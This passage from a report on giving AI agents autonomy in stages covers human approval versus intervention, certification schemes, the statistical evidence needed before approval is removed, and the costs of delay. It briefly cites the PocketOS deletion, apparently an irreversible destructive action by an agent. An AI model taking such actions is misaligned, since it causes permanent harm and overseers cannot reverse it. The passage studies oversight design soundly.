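| Angelidis and colleagues | Published benchmark results, which they reanalysed | The staged protocol; no agent has formally passed even its first stage |
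| Feng and colleagues | Nothing yet in the field | Autonomy certificates and the body to issue them |

The case for staged handovers therefore rests on reasoning and on accidents that a stage would have prevented. A proper test would assign similar teams to either staged or immediate handovers and compare the harm and hours of work in the two groups. Until someone runs this test, copying the structure of these schemes is safer for a company than copying their numbers.

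### Are there levels that agents should never reach?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow with each piece of control that users give up. They call agents "fully autonomous" if they can write and run their own code without preset limits, and conclude that the risks of such agents outweigh their benefits. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the report against other warning systems and found that it was wrong.

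This definition makes the argument narrower than the title suggests. An agent that pays $40 refunds from an account with a daily cap is not fully autonomous in this sense, even if nobody approves the payments. A company could accept the argument and still remove approval for most routine work, as long as it kept limits that the agent couldn't change.

People can rely on intervening, instead of approving actions or ruling out any level of autonomy, when somebody can notice a problem and stop the agent before the damage becomes permanent. The EU's AI Act mostly relies on intervention for high-risk systems. Nobody could have stopped the PocketOS deletion in time, but with the delay that Railway added later, a person checking once a day would have been quick enough. Whether intervention is enough therefore depends less on the agent's level of autonomy than on how long its actions stay reversible.

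For actions that are both irreversible and catastrophic, the stricter view, that approval should never be removed, has more support because showing that an agent is safe enough would take a very long clean record. Suppose a company would tolerate a disaster in no more than one action in a million. To show with 95% confidence that an agent met that standard, it would need about three million trials without a disaster, or 25 years at 10,000 actions a month. A realistic simulation could be much faster, but it would have to reproduce the rare conditions that cause disasters, which are the ones designers are most likely to overlook. Requiring evidence before removing approval for such actions is therefore nearly the same as never removing it.

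Several of the staged schemes limit how far approval can be removed. Eide and Holt define a top level of open autonomy but provide no way to qualify for it, because no available evidence could support it. They also require live supervision whenever a robot physically helps a person. Angelidis and colleagues would let agents act without approval only on minor jobs, such as discarding cloudy satellite images.

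Keeping a person in the process does not automatically make it safer. The people who caught the false alarm in 1980 had a second source of information and good reason to doubt the first, while a user who has approved 50 harmless commands has neither. If a company decides that a kind of action must always have human approval, it needs to give the approver an independent way to check, enough time to use it and few enough requests to stay alert. Otherwise, the agent will be close to autonomous in practice despite the rule.

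### What it costs to wait

Keeping human approval also has drawbacks. In the break-even example, a company whose reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions loses $613 a month by keeping them and gives up 56 hours of work that might prevent more harm elsewhere.

Waiting can cost far more if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. Suppose each mistake costs $2,000, and clerks make three per 1,000 decisions while the agent makes one. At 10,000 decisions a month, each month that the agent only observes leads to 20 additional mistakes, which cost the company $40,000. Companies rarely count this loss because they don't investigate ordinary human mistakes as AI incidents.

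The balance is different where a wrong answer is much worse than a late one. Angelidis and colleagues note that a request the agent declines may delay a rescue service by a few minutes, while a wrong map presented with confidence can lead to deaths. Refunds are closer to the opposite, because the shop can usually correct a wrong payment and customers dislike waiting.

A badly designed test can also hold back a good agent. Suppose a company requires an error rate below one in 1,000 and tests for it by requiring 3,000 actions without a failure. An agent that errs once in 10,000 actions has a tenth of the allowed error rate, yet it would fail this test about a quarter of the time. The company could instead examine 7,750 actions and accept up to three failures. An agent that errs once in 1,000 actions would still fail about 95% of the time, but the better agent would now pass about 99% of the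 time.

At 10,000 actions a month, the longer test takes about 23 days instead of nine. Two extra weeks is a short delay if the alternative is to start again after one unlucky failure, and it is much less than the months an agent can wait for approval when nobody has decided what evidence would be enough. The company should therefore choose the number of actions and the permitted failures before the test begins, so that managers can't loosen or tighten the standard after seeing the results.
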